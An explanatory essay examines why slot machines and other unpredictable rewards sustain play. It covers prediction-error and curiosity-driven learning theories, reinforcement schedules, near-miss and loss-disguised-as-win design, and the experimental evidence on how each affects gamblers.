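# Gambling, variable rewards and engineered unpredictability as exploits of error-driven motivation

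## Prediction errors as motives, and how they can be exploited

Slot machines, social media feeds and loot boxes (packs of random items that players buy inside video games) all give rewards that users cannot predict. Many explanations of why people keep using them start from *prediction error*, the difference between what a system expected and what it observed. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long treated prediction errors as the signal that drives learning. In some theories, people and artificial agents are also motivated by the errors themselves, or by how fast the errors shrink. If those theories are right, a device can keep someone using it by producing the right pattern of surprises, even if the person learns nothing and loses money.

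A very simple slot machine might charge 1 per spin, paying 9 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. It returns 0.9 per spin on average, so the player loses an average of 0.1. Spins are independent of each other. Real machines are far more elaborate, but this one already has the two properties that matter: the player can't predict the next result, and playing costs more than it returns on average.

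### Errors, progress and feeling

Someone walking downstairs in the dark who expects one more step and meets the floor has made a prediction error, even if nothing good or bad follows. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea that such errors drive learning to early work on conditioning, especially an experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin in the late 1960s. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue. The rats learned nothing new about the second cue, although the outcome followed it too. When later experimenters changed the size or sensory qualities of the outcome, learning about the added cue resumed. Learning therefore required the outcome to differ from what the animal expected, not just to occur close in time to the cue.

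A *reward prediction error* is the special case where the quantity in question is reward. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, defines it as the difference between received and predicted reward. A worker who expected a bonus of 500 and gets 300 has an error of −200, though she is 300 better off. A colleague who expected nothing and gets the same 300 has an error of +300. In the simplest learning rule, with r for the reward, V for the expectation and η for a learning rate between 0 and 1:

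δ = r − V, and then V ← V + ηδ

The error δ moves the expectation towards the reward, so the next error is smaller if the reward stays the same. Fuller versions of the rule also include changes in the reward expected later.

*Learning progress* is the fall in a learner's prediction error on an activity over time. Someone who takes up darts expects each dart to land where she aims it. In her first week the darts land 12 cm away on average, and a month later they land 5 cm away, so she has made 7 cm of progress. A club player who has missed by 2 cm for years has smaller errors but no learning progress. The size of an error is separate from its *error dynamics*, which is how it rises or falls over time, and either could motivate a learner.

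The words "on an activity" matter in that definition. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) gives a common formula for robots: the mean error in one time window minus the mean error in the next. A robot that applies it across different kinds of situation can alternate between a predictable one and an unpredictable one, making its error rise and fall. It would be rewarded each time it turned from a leaf in the wind to a blank wall, despite having learned nothing about either. Comparing errors only within one kind of situation prevents this.

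*Valence* is the positive or negative quality of a feeling. For example, hunger is unpleasant, and the first mouthfuls of a meal are pleasant to a hungry person. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys proposes that valence is the rate at which prediction error falls or rises, and treats hunger as a gap between the expected and actual state of the body. This theory is contested, and the definition of valence doesn't depend on it.

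### What more spins can and cannot teach

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the word is *reducible* because learning removes it, whereas uncertainty about a fair toss is *irreducible* because it remains however much one learns. Statisticians use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for roughly this distinction.

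A slot machine has both uncertainty that play can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. A newcomer can learn the odds by watching, but knowing the odds doesn't reveal what the next spin will pay. Suppose the player predicts each payout by averaging the previous ones. The variance of a payout is 7.29, so after n spins the expected squared error of the next prediction is 7.29 × (1 + 1/n). That is 8.02 after 10 spins, 7.36 after 100 and 7.30 after 1,000. Further play can bring the expected error closer to 7.29 but not below it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same diminishing returns for coin tosses: going from 10 observations to 1,000 cuts the uncertainty about the odds tenfold, while the next 1,000 cut it only by a factor of 1.41.

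Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on who is observing and what they observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an opposite example, in which a learner watches fair coin flips from one source but never samples a second source, which always shows the same hidden bit. The flips never reveal the bit, although a single look at the second source would. So uncertainty can come entirely from ignorance and still persist however much data the learner gets from the sources it happens to sample.

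A technician who could read a slot machine's program and internal state might predict the next spin, and a printed notice could give the odds at once. The player has only the results of earlier spins, which can't remove the uncertainty about the next one.

### Three kinds of system in front of the machine

A *reward learner* wants reward and uses reward prediction errors only to correct its expectations. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* calls errors in this role "teaching signals", which is the standard term. Once a reward learner has learned the odds, it stops playing, because each spin loses 0.1 on average and walking away loses nothing.

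Players need many spins to learn the odds, though. The machine pays out on one spin in ten, a rate of 0.1, and players would break even at one in nine, or 0.111. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors takes about 2,900 spins, over which a player loses about 290 times the stake on average. After 100 spins, roughly three players in ten are ahead. Some people may gamble simply because they have not yet played enough to know that the machine loses them money on average. This does not explain why people who do know it keep playing.

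Schultz also writes that reward prediction errors "make us strive for more rewards", which gives the signal a part in motivation as well as in learning. Striving for reward is still different from striving for error. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, works out what would happen if an agent did seek reward prediction errors, counting pleasant surprises as gains and disappointments as losses. When one adds up its discounted future errors, each intermediate estimate of value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

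U = V_true − V_estimated

where U is the total error that the agent can expect. (The derivation holds the estimate fixed, or lets it change only slowly.) If the estimate is exact, U is zero, and such an agent has no reason to go on playing. If the agent overrates the machine, U is negative and the agent should avoid it. Only an agent that underrates the machine should find it attractive, and then only until the estimate catches up. This is awkward for the common idea that gamblers are simply chasing pleasant surprises, since a gambler who expects too much of the machine has mostly disappointments coming.

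An *error seeker* is instead rewarded for the size of its own prediction error, whether the surprise is good or bad. Engineers build such agents to explore places where the task gives little feedback. The error serves as an *intrinsic reward*, meaning that the agent computes it rather than receiving it for the task. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the original formulation of artificial curiosity, in 1991, and its weakness in random environments quickly became apparent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even an agent with a perfect model of its world heads for the most random events available, because its expected reward is the entropy (average unpredictability) of what happens next. Researchers call a source of randomness that traps an agent this way a *noisy television*.

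The error seeker should therefore stay at the slot machine if its curiosity outweighs its losses. With known odds, the result of a spin carries about 0.47 bits of entropy. If the agent adds its intrinsic reward to its winnings with a weight β, it gains on balance whenever 0.47β exceeds the average loss of 0.1 per spin, so any β above about 0.21 is enough, and learning will never change that. But a fair coin carries a full bit per toss and costs nothing, so a pure error seeker that cared only about whether it won or lost would leave the machine for the coin. People seldom spend an evening tossing a coin for no stake, so unpredictability alone can hardly explain why they stay at a slot machine.

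A *progress seeker* is an agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) built a well-known version for robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, and Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) placed such rewards in a wider typology in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*. A progress seeker ignores both what it has already mastered, where the error stays low, and noise, where the error stays high. *World Discovery Models* (2019) explains that this type of reward copes with noise because it is the difference between two large errors of similar size, which is small. The large errors show that the agent lacks a great deal of information, and the small difference shows that it can extract no more.

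Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, formalize this. Their agent's reward is the expected error of the previous version of its model minus the error of the current version. Under their assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They also prove that if the agent compares single samples instead of using the expectation, the reward can be negative even though the model has learned.

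A progress seeker that measures its progress well should play a slot machine for a short time and leave. Its expected squared error falls by about 0.0073 per spin between the 10th spin and the 100th, but by about 0.00007 per spin, a hundredth as much, between the 100th and the 1,000th. A cruder progress seeker that only compared its error on one spin with its error on the next could go wrong, because a win followed by an ordinary loss would look like a sudden improvement.

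### What counts as an exploit

An *exploit* produces the signal a drive responds to without the benefit that the signal normally indicates. For example, sweetness normally indicates sugar, but an artificial sweetener provides the taste without the calories. An exploit is possible only when the signal and the benefit can be separated, which rules out cases where the signal is itself the benefit.

Drives that respond to error can be exploited because error is an indirect measure. Van de Cruys describes reducing prediction error as a proxy for fitness, useful because in the long run it keeps an organism within the bodily states in which it can survive. A proxy can be reliable in the surroundings where it evolved, or where an engineer tested it, and unreliable elsewhere. The conditions that make it fail differ between kinds of system.

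| System | Signal | What the signal normally indicates | What an exploit has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learner | Positive reward prediction error | This option is better than expected | Positive errors that persist when expectations should have caught up |
| Error seeker | Large prediction error | There is something here to learn | Randomness |
| Progress seeker | Falling prediction error | The learner's model is improving | A fall in error, or the appearance of one, without learning |

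An exploit can arise without anyone intending it, as when a robot gets stuck in front of rustling leaves. A losing gamble is not always an exploit, since a person may pay 10 to spend an evening at the gambling machines, know the odds, enjoy the evening and go home. To call something an exploit, one has to identify the drive, the signal and the missing benefit.

Some drives are also harder to exploit than others. Gershman lists resistance to self-deception as one feature of a good rule for choosing goals. He argues that an agent that seeks positive reward prediction errors has some of this resistance, because if it convinced itself that everything was rewarding, its expectations would rise to match and the errors would vanish.

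In theory, a slot machine fully exploits an error seeker and no other kind of agent. It takes in more money than it pays out, so a reward learner with accurate expectations should stop playing. There is nothing to learn beyond its odds, so a progress seeker that accurately measures its own progress should stop once it has learned them. Yet many people keep playing, including some who know the odds. Perhaps something about the machine keeps their expectations or their sense of progress inaccurate, or perhaps they keep playing for reasons that have little to do with prediction error.

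## Why unpredictable payment sustains behaviour

Behaviourist psychologists explained persistent gambling without mentioning prediction errors. They thought players stay at a slot machine because of its *schedule of reinforcement*, the rule that determines which responses are rewarded. (Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, such as grain for a hungry pigeon.) The American psychologist B. F. Skinner discovered the effects of these schedules by accident around 1930. According to a later foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957), he was running out of food pellets one Saturday afternoon, so he began rewarding his rats' bar presses only once a minute, and was amazed to find that they pressed more.

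### Four payment rules

Charles Ferster and Skinner went on to record about 70,000 hours of behaviour, mostly pigeons pecking a key for grain. They usually tested only two birds on each schedule and used no statistics, but the effects were large enough to see on the charts. A *ratio* schedule requires a number of responses before a reward, while an *interval* schedule requires a period of time to pass before a response is rewarded. Either requirement can be fixed or variable.

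| Schedule | Which response pays | Typical pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ratio | Every nth, such as every 100th | A pause after each payment, then fast responding |
| Variable ratio | One that comes after an unpredictable number of others, around a set average | Fast responding, with few pauses just before a payment |
| Fixed interval | The first after a set time, such as 5 minutes | Slow at first, then faster as the payment falls due |
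| Variable interval | The first after an unpredictable time, around a set average | A roughly constant, moderate rate |

Pigeons on a fixed-ratio schedule pause after each reward because the next peck never produces grain. On a variable-ratio schedule it sometimes does, so the bird has less reason to wait. On both schedules, a bird that pecks twice as fast also gets twice as much grain per minute, whereas on an interval schedule extra pecks gain it little.

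Ferster and Skinner put two birds on a variable-ratio schedule that required between 1 and 720 pecks for each reward, with an average of 360. After six sessions, one bird averaged about 1.5 pecks per second and the other 2 to 2.5. In a later session, one of them kept up about 7 per second for long stretches, although it took long pauses the next day. The experimenters had to raise the average gradually, because a bird that went straight from a reward for every peck to a large ratio stopped pecking. Any bird also stopped if the average rose too high.

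The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022) quotes Skinner calling the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, collects his other remarks on gambling. Skinner observed that someone who can't sell a car to one man for $3,000 may be able to sell it to 3,000 men for $1 each, if those men have a history of taking chances that sometimes paid. He thought the gambler's long-term gain or loss was "almost irrelevant" because behaviour depends on its immediate consequences.

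### Every spin has the same chance

Slot machines use a *random-ratio* schedule, on which every response has the same chance of paying. On the variable-ratio schedules that laboratories use, the chance can depend on how many responses have failed since the last payment. Haw (2008), in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement*, illustrates this with a schedule that pays after 1, 2, 3 or 4 responses, each equally often. The chance that the next response pays is 0.25 just after a payment, 0.33 after one failure, 0.50 after two and 1.00 after three.

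The machine described earlier charges 1 per spin and pays 9 on one spin in ten. An engineer could rebuild it as a variable ratio, with waits of 1 to 19 spins equally likely. It would still pay once in ten spins on average, but the chance of a win would be 1 in 19 just after a win and 1 in 8 after eleven losses in a row. A player could let someone else lose eleven times, take over, and expect to gain 0.125 on the next spin. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is "due" after a run of losses, would be correct on this machine.

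On the real machine, the chance of winning is 1 in 10 whether the player has just won, lost eleven times or lost a hundred times, and the player loses 0.1 per spin on average. This loss is as good a reason to leave after the first spin as after the five-hundredth, so no spin is a natural place to stop.

Random ratios also produce many short waits and a few very long ones. On the one-in-ten machine, half of all wins come within seven spins of the previous win, but about one wait in 21 lasts longer than 29 spins. Haw placed 856 bets on a real machine that paid on average once in 2.56 bets, and found that the first press after a win paid again over 35% of the time. Players can also change the schedule by betting on more of the lines where symbols can match. In 428 bets at each setting, the payment rate rose from one in 3.00 bets on 10 lines to one in 2.20 on 20 lines, and the longest run without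 a payment fell from 12 bets to 7. Playing more lines also raises the stake, so the player wins more often but loses money faster.

It is uncertain whether people behave differently on the two schedules. Haw found only one published comparison, by Hurlburt, Knapp and Knowles (1980), in which 20 students gambled pretend money on a computer and bet similarly on both. With so few students, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

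### Why behaviour outlasts payment

Behaviour that has been rewarded only some of the time continues for longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that has been rewarded every time. Psychologists call this seemingly paradoxical result the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*, where extinction is the decline of a response that is no longer rewarded.

The paradox disappears if one thinks of the player as trying to work out whether the machine has stopped paying. Suppose a working machine pays with probability p and a broken one never pays. A loss is certain on the broken machine and has probability 1 − p on the working one, so each loss multiplies the odds that the machine is broken by 1/(1 − p). After n straight losses,

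odds that it has stopped = starting odds × [1/(1 − p)]ⁿ

If the player starts at even odds, these are the numbers of losses needed before it is at least 20 to 1 that payment has stopped:

| How often the machine used to pay | Losses needed | Payments missed by then, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every spin | 1 | 1.0 |
| 7 spins in 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 spin in 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 spins in 10 | 9 | 2.7 |
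| 1 spin in 10 | 29 | 2.9 |

Someone who keeps playing the one-in-ten machine through 20 losses can therefore reasonably believe that it still works. A pigeon can behave the same way without calculating anything, as long as it gives up only when its recent experience differs enough from what it is used to.

The figures in the last column are close to what a different account of extinction predicts. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) describes a timing theory by Gallistel and Gibbon in which an animal gives up after the same number of missed payments whether payment used to be regular or intermittent. In the table, this number is nearly constant once payment is rare but lower when payment is frequent.

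James and colleagues tested the persistence of 122 people from the University of Nottingham on a simulated slot machine. On each spin, a player could gamble 3p or skip. The machine paid on either 30% or 70% of spins, with an average win of 20p, and spins were either 3 or 10 seconds apart. Once players had £10, the machine stopped paying for 50 spins without warning.

Players used to the 30% machine persisted far longer. For someone of average impulsivity and depression, the simpler of the paper's two statistical models implies that they gambled on about 19 of the 50 dead spins when spins were 3 seconds apart and about 26 when they were 10 seconds apart. For the 70% machine, the numbers are about 8 and 6. All of these exceed the table's thresholds of 9 and 3 losses, but the players had no reason to start at even odds. Someone who began 1,000 to 1 confident that the machine was working would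 need 28 losses on the 30% machine and 9 on the 70% one. That is a reasonable match, but many different results could be matched by choosing the starting odds afterwards. Counting losses also can't explain why players of the 30% machine persisted longer when the gap between spins was longer.

The experiment has weaknesses that probably exaggerate the effect. A player who started with nothing and gambled on every spin would need roughly 250 spins to reach £10 on the 30% machine but only about 75 on the 70% one, so the more persistent players had also had far more practice. The experimenters replaced eighteen people who dropped out, mostly from the group with the 30% machine and the long gaps, and excluded three who had stopped almost as soon as they reached £10. However, James and colleagues cite a series of slot-machine experiments from the 1950s in which Lewis and Duncan also found more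 persistence after rarer wins.

The inference problem is a limited explanation of gambling, because real slot machines do not stop paying. A player who concludes after 20 losses that the machine still works is probably right, but will still lose 0.1 per spin on average by continuing. The player's mistake is to treat evidence that the machine can pay as a reason to keep playing.

### Early wins and gradual thinning

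Skinner thought that early luck turns people into gamblers. In the laboratory, an experimenter can "stretch" a ratio by starting with frequent payments and slowly making them rarer. Skinner suggested that a professional gambler does this on purpose by letting a victim win at first, and that it happens by chance to anyone whose early good luck gradually gets worse. In 1977 he wrote a satirical letter to the *New York Times*, summarized by Knapp, proposing that schools train children to gamble so that gambling could replace taxation. Kindergarten pupils would buy penny tickets at very favourable odds, and the odds would worsen each year until the pupils left school as lifelong lottery players.

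This proposal depends on payments thinning gradually. If a machine pays often at first and then abruptly stops, the partial-reinforcement effect predicts that the player will leave sooner, as the Nottingham players on the 70% machine did. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons also gave up when rewards suddenly became rare. Early wins could therefore lead a gambler to play for longer or quit sooner, depending on what follows them.

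A single large early win needn't affect how often the player expects to win. However, Zack, St. George and Clark (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, suggest that it may contribute to gambling problems by creating expectations that later play can't meet. The experimental evidence is mixed. James and colleagues report that Kassinove and Schare (2001) varied big wins on a simulated machine and found no effect on how long people continued once it stopped paying, although near-misses (losses that look close to wins) did affect this. Haw cites a 2004 experiment by Weatherly, Sauter and King to support the idea that the position of wins within a session affects persistence.

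Early luck is also too common to cause compulsive gambling by itself. On the one-in-ten machine, about 26% of newcomers are ahead after ten spins, and far fewer than that become compulsive gamblers.

### Persistence and preference

None of this shows that people or animals like unpredictable rewards. An animal may persist on a variable schedule because it can't tell when the rewards have stopped, even if it would prefer a regular one. To test which schedule it prefers, an experimenter has to let it choose between them.

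Pigeons' sessions were substantially longer when the birds had the option to gamble than when they could only earn each payment with a fixed 30 pecks. This is weak evidence of enjoyment, since a bird that gambles and loses has to work longer for the same food. Experiments that gave animals no choice have had conflicting results. James and colleagues cite work by Madden and colleagues (2007) suggesting that animals persevere more on random than on fixed ratios, especially when payments are very rare, but also an experiment by Crossman and colleagues (1987) that found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios.

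Even a clear preference for the variable option would not prove a taste for surprise. Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second and chooses between a key that always takes 10 pecks to produce a reward and a key that takes either 1 or 19, equally often, so that both average 10. Psychologists commonly model the value of a delayed reward as 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 per second, the fixed key is worth 1/11, or 0.09. The variable key is worth the average of 1/2 and 1/20, or 0.275, which is about three times as much. For any positive k, the short wait adds more value than the long wait removes. An impatient reward learner would therefore choose the variable key without being an error seeker.

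Skinner was inconsistent about why people gamble. He dismissed excitement as a motive, regarding it as a by-product of the reinforcement schedule. But in a 1983 book of advice for old people, which Knapp quotes, he and Margaret Vaughan wrote that people gamble "because of the unpredictability of the results", which is much closer to saying that they seek prediction errors.

### Does the schedule explain gambling?

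Popular accounts often make a stronger claim than the experiments support. Nautilus' *Addicted to Anticipation*, for example, states that gambling addiction "rests on intermittent reinforcement alone". The same article reports that over 95% of gamblers never develop an addiction. Since all gamblers play on intermittent schedules, the schedule alone can't explain why a few are unable to stop. Skinner attributed such differences to each person's history of wins and losses, but Knapp concedes that these histories are often difficult to obtain.

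Laskowski, Dorchak and colleagues observed in *Can Slot-Machine Reward Schedules Induce Gambling Addiction in Rats?* (2019) that random-ratio schedules are highly motivating, but that animal models of gambling had yet to show the compulsivity typical of drug addiction.

Laboratory subjects also rarely stake anything on each response. Ferster and Skinner kept their pigeons below normal weight and often let them earn a whole day's food in a session, so a bird that kept pecking gained food, whereas a gambler who keeps playing loses money. Skinner replied that pecking uses energy, and that an experimenter can raise the number of pecks required for food until the bird uses more energy than it gets back. That would resemble gambling at a loss, but the same birds stopped responding when the average requirement went too high, so the schedule can sustain a loss only within limits. Players of the Nottingham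 machine did stake money, but while it was paying out, even the 30% version earned them about 4p per spin. Once the payouts stopped, a player who gambled on all 50 spins that followed lost only £1.50 of the £10 already won. This shows that people will pay a little to continue after a profitable period, but not that they will keep playing through years of losses.

The hardest objection to answer is that irregular rewards are common outside gambling. Skinner listed hunting, fishing, prospecting, scientific research and writing among the activities that variable-ratio schedules sustain, and noted that people tend to call persistence in them "dedication". Zack and colleagues regard uncertain reward as the defining feature of gambling, but they raise the same objection to their own theory, since much of daily life is uncertain and most daily activities are not addictive.

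They offer several replies. One is that the pull of a reward depends on need. A large debt makes a large payout attractive in the way that hunger makes food attractive, and ordinary rewards are too small to satisfy it. Another is that gambling combines several uncertainties, since the player doesn't know whether a win will come or how large it will be. They add that machine gambling can absorb people so completely that they escape from their worries for a while. (They also argue that repeated uncertainty makes the brain increasingly responsive to gambling cues, which belongs with the question of how gambling becomes compulsive.)

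Of these explanations, combined uncertainty is the weakest, because fishing has it too, since an angler doesn't know whether a fish will bite, when, or how big it will be. Need and escape are more plausible, and could explain why one person keeps playing a machine that bores another. But both add something to the reward schedule, so accepting either means giving up the claim that the schedule alone sustains the behaviour.

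Skinner argued that persistence in research or fishing may produce a discovery, a meal or at least some exercise, whereas gambling "commits a person to repetitious, stultifying behavior". In most activities that reward people irregularly, an occasional success is also a sign that further effort is worthwhile. A win at a slot machine is not, which makes the machine a good candidate for an exploit of a reward learner. This explains why persistence is costly for the gambler, but not why some people persist so much longer than others.

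## Near-misses, disguised losses and other slot-machine features

Commercial slot machines have many features that the one-in-ten machine lacks, and some of them could keep a player's expectations wrong no matter how long she plays. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), a study of the slot-machine industry, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed Las Vegas gamblers and people who design the machines. *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential* (Myles, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites her for the argument that trying to maximize profit has led companies to design features that start and maintain addictive play. Interviews can reveal what designers wanted and how gamblers felt, but measuring how much a particular feature changes play requires experiments.

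### One spin

A program inside the machine constantly produces random numbers, even when nobody is playing. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, put the rate at about 1,000 a second. When a player presses the button, the machine takes the latest numbers, one for each reel, which settles the result before the reels start to turn. According to Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, the machine picks each reel's symbol by dividing its number by how many symbols the reel has and adding 1 to the remainder. For example, 326,789 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so a three-symbol reel stops at its third symbol.

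On some slot machines, the visible symbols are not equally likely to come up. Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used a freedom-of-information law to obtain the manufacturer's design sheets for four games in Ontario, Canada. One of them, Double Diamond Deluxe, has mechanical reels with 22 stopping positions each. The program draws from a "virtual reel" of 72 equally likely positions, and several virtual positions can lead to the same physical one. The top symbol on the first reel has one virtual position, while the blanks on either side of it have five each. In 72 spins, the symbol therefore lands on average once on the payline, the row where matching symbols win, and ten times just above or below it.

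Suppose each of the three reels has one top symbol, weighted in this way. The table compares this machine with one whose 22 physical positions are equally likely, as a player would assume from watching the reels.

| Result | Equally likely positions | Weighted positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jackpot (three top symbols on the payline) | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 373,248 |
| Two on the payline, the third just above or below | 1 in 1,775 | 1 in 12,442 |
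| All three in view, but not all on the payline | 1 in 410 | 1 in 281 |

Weighting makes the jackpot 35 times rarer, yet the player sees all three top symbols at once more often than before. The strictest kind of near-miss, with two symbols on the payline and the third beside it, becomes less common. But the player now sees 30 of these for every jackpot instead of 6, so the jackpot looks much easier to win than it is.

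The two video games in the Ontario sample produce near-misses by distributing symbols unevenly across the reels, without weighting them. In Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a bonus round begins when lobsters appear on the first three reels of a line. The first reel has 2 lobsters among its 47 symbols, while the second and third have 5 and 6. For each line that starts the bonus, about 22 others show lobsters on the second and third reels but not the first.

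### Losing with music

A multi-line slot machine takes bets on many paths across the screen. Suppose a player bets 1 credit on each of 20 lines, and four of the lines pay 2 credits each. She gets back 8 of her 20 credits, a loss of 12, but the machine highlights the four lines, displays the 8 credits as a win and plays a tune. This is called a *loss disguised as a win*. When a spin returns nothing, the machine stays silent. Harrigan and colleagues describe a real example from a game called Money Storm, in which nine of the 20 lines paid 2 credits each and the player lost 2 credits overall.

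Betting on more lines makes these events far more common. Harrigan and colleagues played Money Storm for 5,000 spins on one line and 5,000 on 20 lines. The machine paid something on 15.4% of spins with one line and on 47.9% with 20, but it returned the same percentage of the money staked, because each line is a separate bet that loses the same percentage on average.

Harrigan and Dixon calculated all 259 million possible outcomes of Lobstermania. A player betting on all 15 lines gets something back on 33.5% of spins, but 61% of those payments are smaller than the stake. The machine presents about one spin in three as a win, but the player gets back at least the stake on only about one in eight.

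Disguised losses also break up the losing runs that might lead a player to leave. A player betting on one line of Money Storm has about a 19% chance of getting nothing back on any of her next ten spins, compared with about 0.15% on 20 lines. The Nottingham players kept playing longer when wins had been rarer, but that was after their machine had stopped paying out altogether.

### Near-misses: arousal, desire and actual play

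Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. A near-miss can be a sign of improvement in a game of skill, but on a slot machine it has no bearing on the next spin.

A near-miss should give a reward learner no more reason to keep playing than an ordinary loss does. Suppose the jackpot on the weighted machine is worth 1,000 credits and the reels stop one at a time. Before the spin, the jackpot adds less than 0.01 credits to the player's expected winnings. It adds 13.9 after two top symbols have landed, and nothing once the third reel misses. The player has a positive prediction error and then a negative one, which sum to the error from an ordinary loss. A player who thinks all 22 positions are equally likely would expect 45 credits after the second symbol instead of 13.9. She would be more excited and then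 more disappointed, but would still have no better reason to spin again.

People react physically to near-misses. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 51 studies. Of the 11 that measured sweating through skin conductance, 10 found large responses to near-misses. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* adds that findings differ on how these responses compare with responses to wins and ordinary losses. Sweating is also a poor guide to pleasure, since people sweat when they are frustrated, and most of the studies in which people reported how outcomes felt found near-misses less pleasant than other outcomes.

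Near-misses also seem to make people want to keep playing. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) had people play a simplified slot machine. The players rated near-misses as less pleasant than "full-misses", but said near-misses made them want to play more, though only on trials where they had arranged the gamble themselves.

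Clark and colleagues also found that near-misses activated parts of the striatum and insula, brain regions that responded to monetary wins too. According to Discover's *Slot Machine Near Misses Are Perfectly Tuned to Stoke the Addiction*, they scanned only 15 volunteers. The players' own ratings suggest that they didn't experience near-misses as small wins, and the overlap in brain activity doesn't show that they did. The results fit better with the idea that a near-miss makes someone want a reward without giving any enjoyment.

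The evidence that near-misses make people play for longer is much weaker. In the experiment by Kassinove and Schare mentioned earlier, different groups saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the wins stopped, they made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further plays, respectively. Pisklak and colleagues criticize this widely cited result. The standard deviation in the 30% group was 11.5, larger than the mean, so a few very persistent players may have raised the average. The experimenters also removed the near-misses along with the wins, so players saw none during these further plays.

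An experiment by Côté and colleagues avoided this second problem. Participants first played 48 trials with 9 wins and 12 near-misses. The wins then stopped for everyone, but one group continued to see near-misses, and that group played significantly more. However, the experimenters had placed a near-miss before every win in the first phase, so a near-miss gave a 75% chance of winning on the next trial, and any other result gave no chance. The players therefore had good reason to learn that near-misses predicted wins, which they don't on a commercial machine.

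Other attempts to find the effect have mostly failed:

- Strickland and Grote found that more people chose to continue after seeing winning symbols often on the first reels to stop, but those who continued did not play more games on average. Reid repeated the experiment twice without a significant result.
- MacLin and colleagues found the most persistence at a near-miss rate of 45%, but the differences were not statistically significant.
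- Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments. Only one found that the rate of near-misses mattered, and in that one the most effective rate was 66%.
- Sundali and colleagues analysed casino records from 36 people playing electronic roulette and found no sign that near-misses led them to play longer or bet more often.

These results cast doubt on the claim, made in many later papers, that a near-miss rate of around 30% keeps people playing longest. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites Côté, Kassinove and MacLin for it, but only Kassinove and Schare found a peak at 30%.

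Pisklak and colleagues then tested pigeons, and later people, on a game with either near-misses or equally frequent "far-misses", and measured how long the subjects kept playing once rewards stopped. Near-misses made no difference in either species. A third experiment raised a problem with the method. The researchers paired a symbol with food until pigeons clearly responded to it, which should have made the symbol rewarding in itself, but it didn't make the birds persist when the food stopped. If the method can't detect the effect of a symbol that predicted food, it could easily miss a smaller effect of near-misses.

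Stange and Dixon (2020) ran a preregistered scratch-card experiment, publishing their analysis plan in advance. Near-misses increased people's urge to continue gambling compared with ordinary losses, but did not affect how many of them bought more cards. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organization, summarizes the experiment under the title of the study it followed up, *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*.

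Near-misses probably give people a brief urge to continue, but nobody has shown convincingly that the urge keeps them at the machine. It might matter more for people who already have a gambling problem. Most of the persistence experiments used students or excluded probable problem gamblers, and Pisklak has urged other researchers to test problem gamblers, according to the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*.

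### Do players treat disguised losses as wins?

The evidence on disguised losses is more consistent. Myles and colleagues cite many experiments in which games with disguised losses led both novices and experienced gamblers to overestimate how often they had won more than they staked. Players who describe their results aloud tend to call these losses wins. Even people who only watch someone play overestimate the number of wins.

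Myles and colleagues tested whether the brain makes the same mistake. They recorded electrical activity in the brains of 32 people, mostly students who rarely gambled, during 360 bets of 90 credits each. Half the bets paid nothing, and a fifth were disguised losses that paid 30 or 50 credits. The rest were small wins of 130 or 150 credits and large wins of 450. They measured the *reward positivity*, a change in voltage at the scalp roughly a quarter of a second after someone sees a result better than the alternatives.

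| Payment on a 90-credit bet | Average reward positivity (microvolts) | Switched games on the next bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.8 | 33% |
| 30 or 50 | 7.3 or 8.0 | 24% |
| 130 or 150 | 8.3 | 18% |
| 450 | 9.7 | 19% |

Players' responses to disguised losses were much closer to those for small wins than to those for clear losses. They could choose between two games with identical odds, and they switched less often after a disguised loss than after a clear one.

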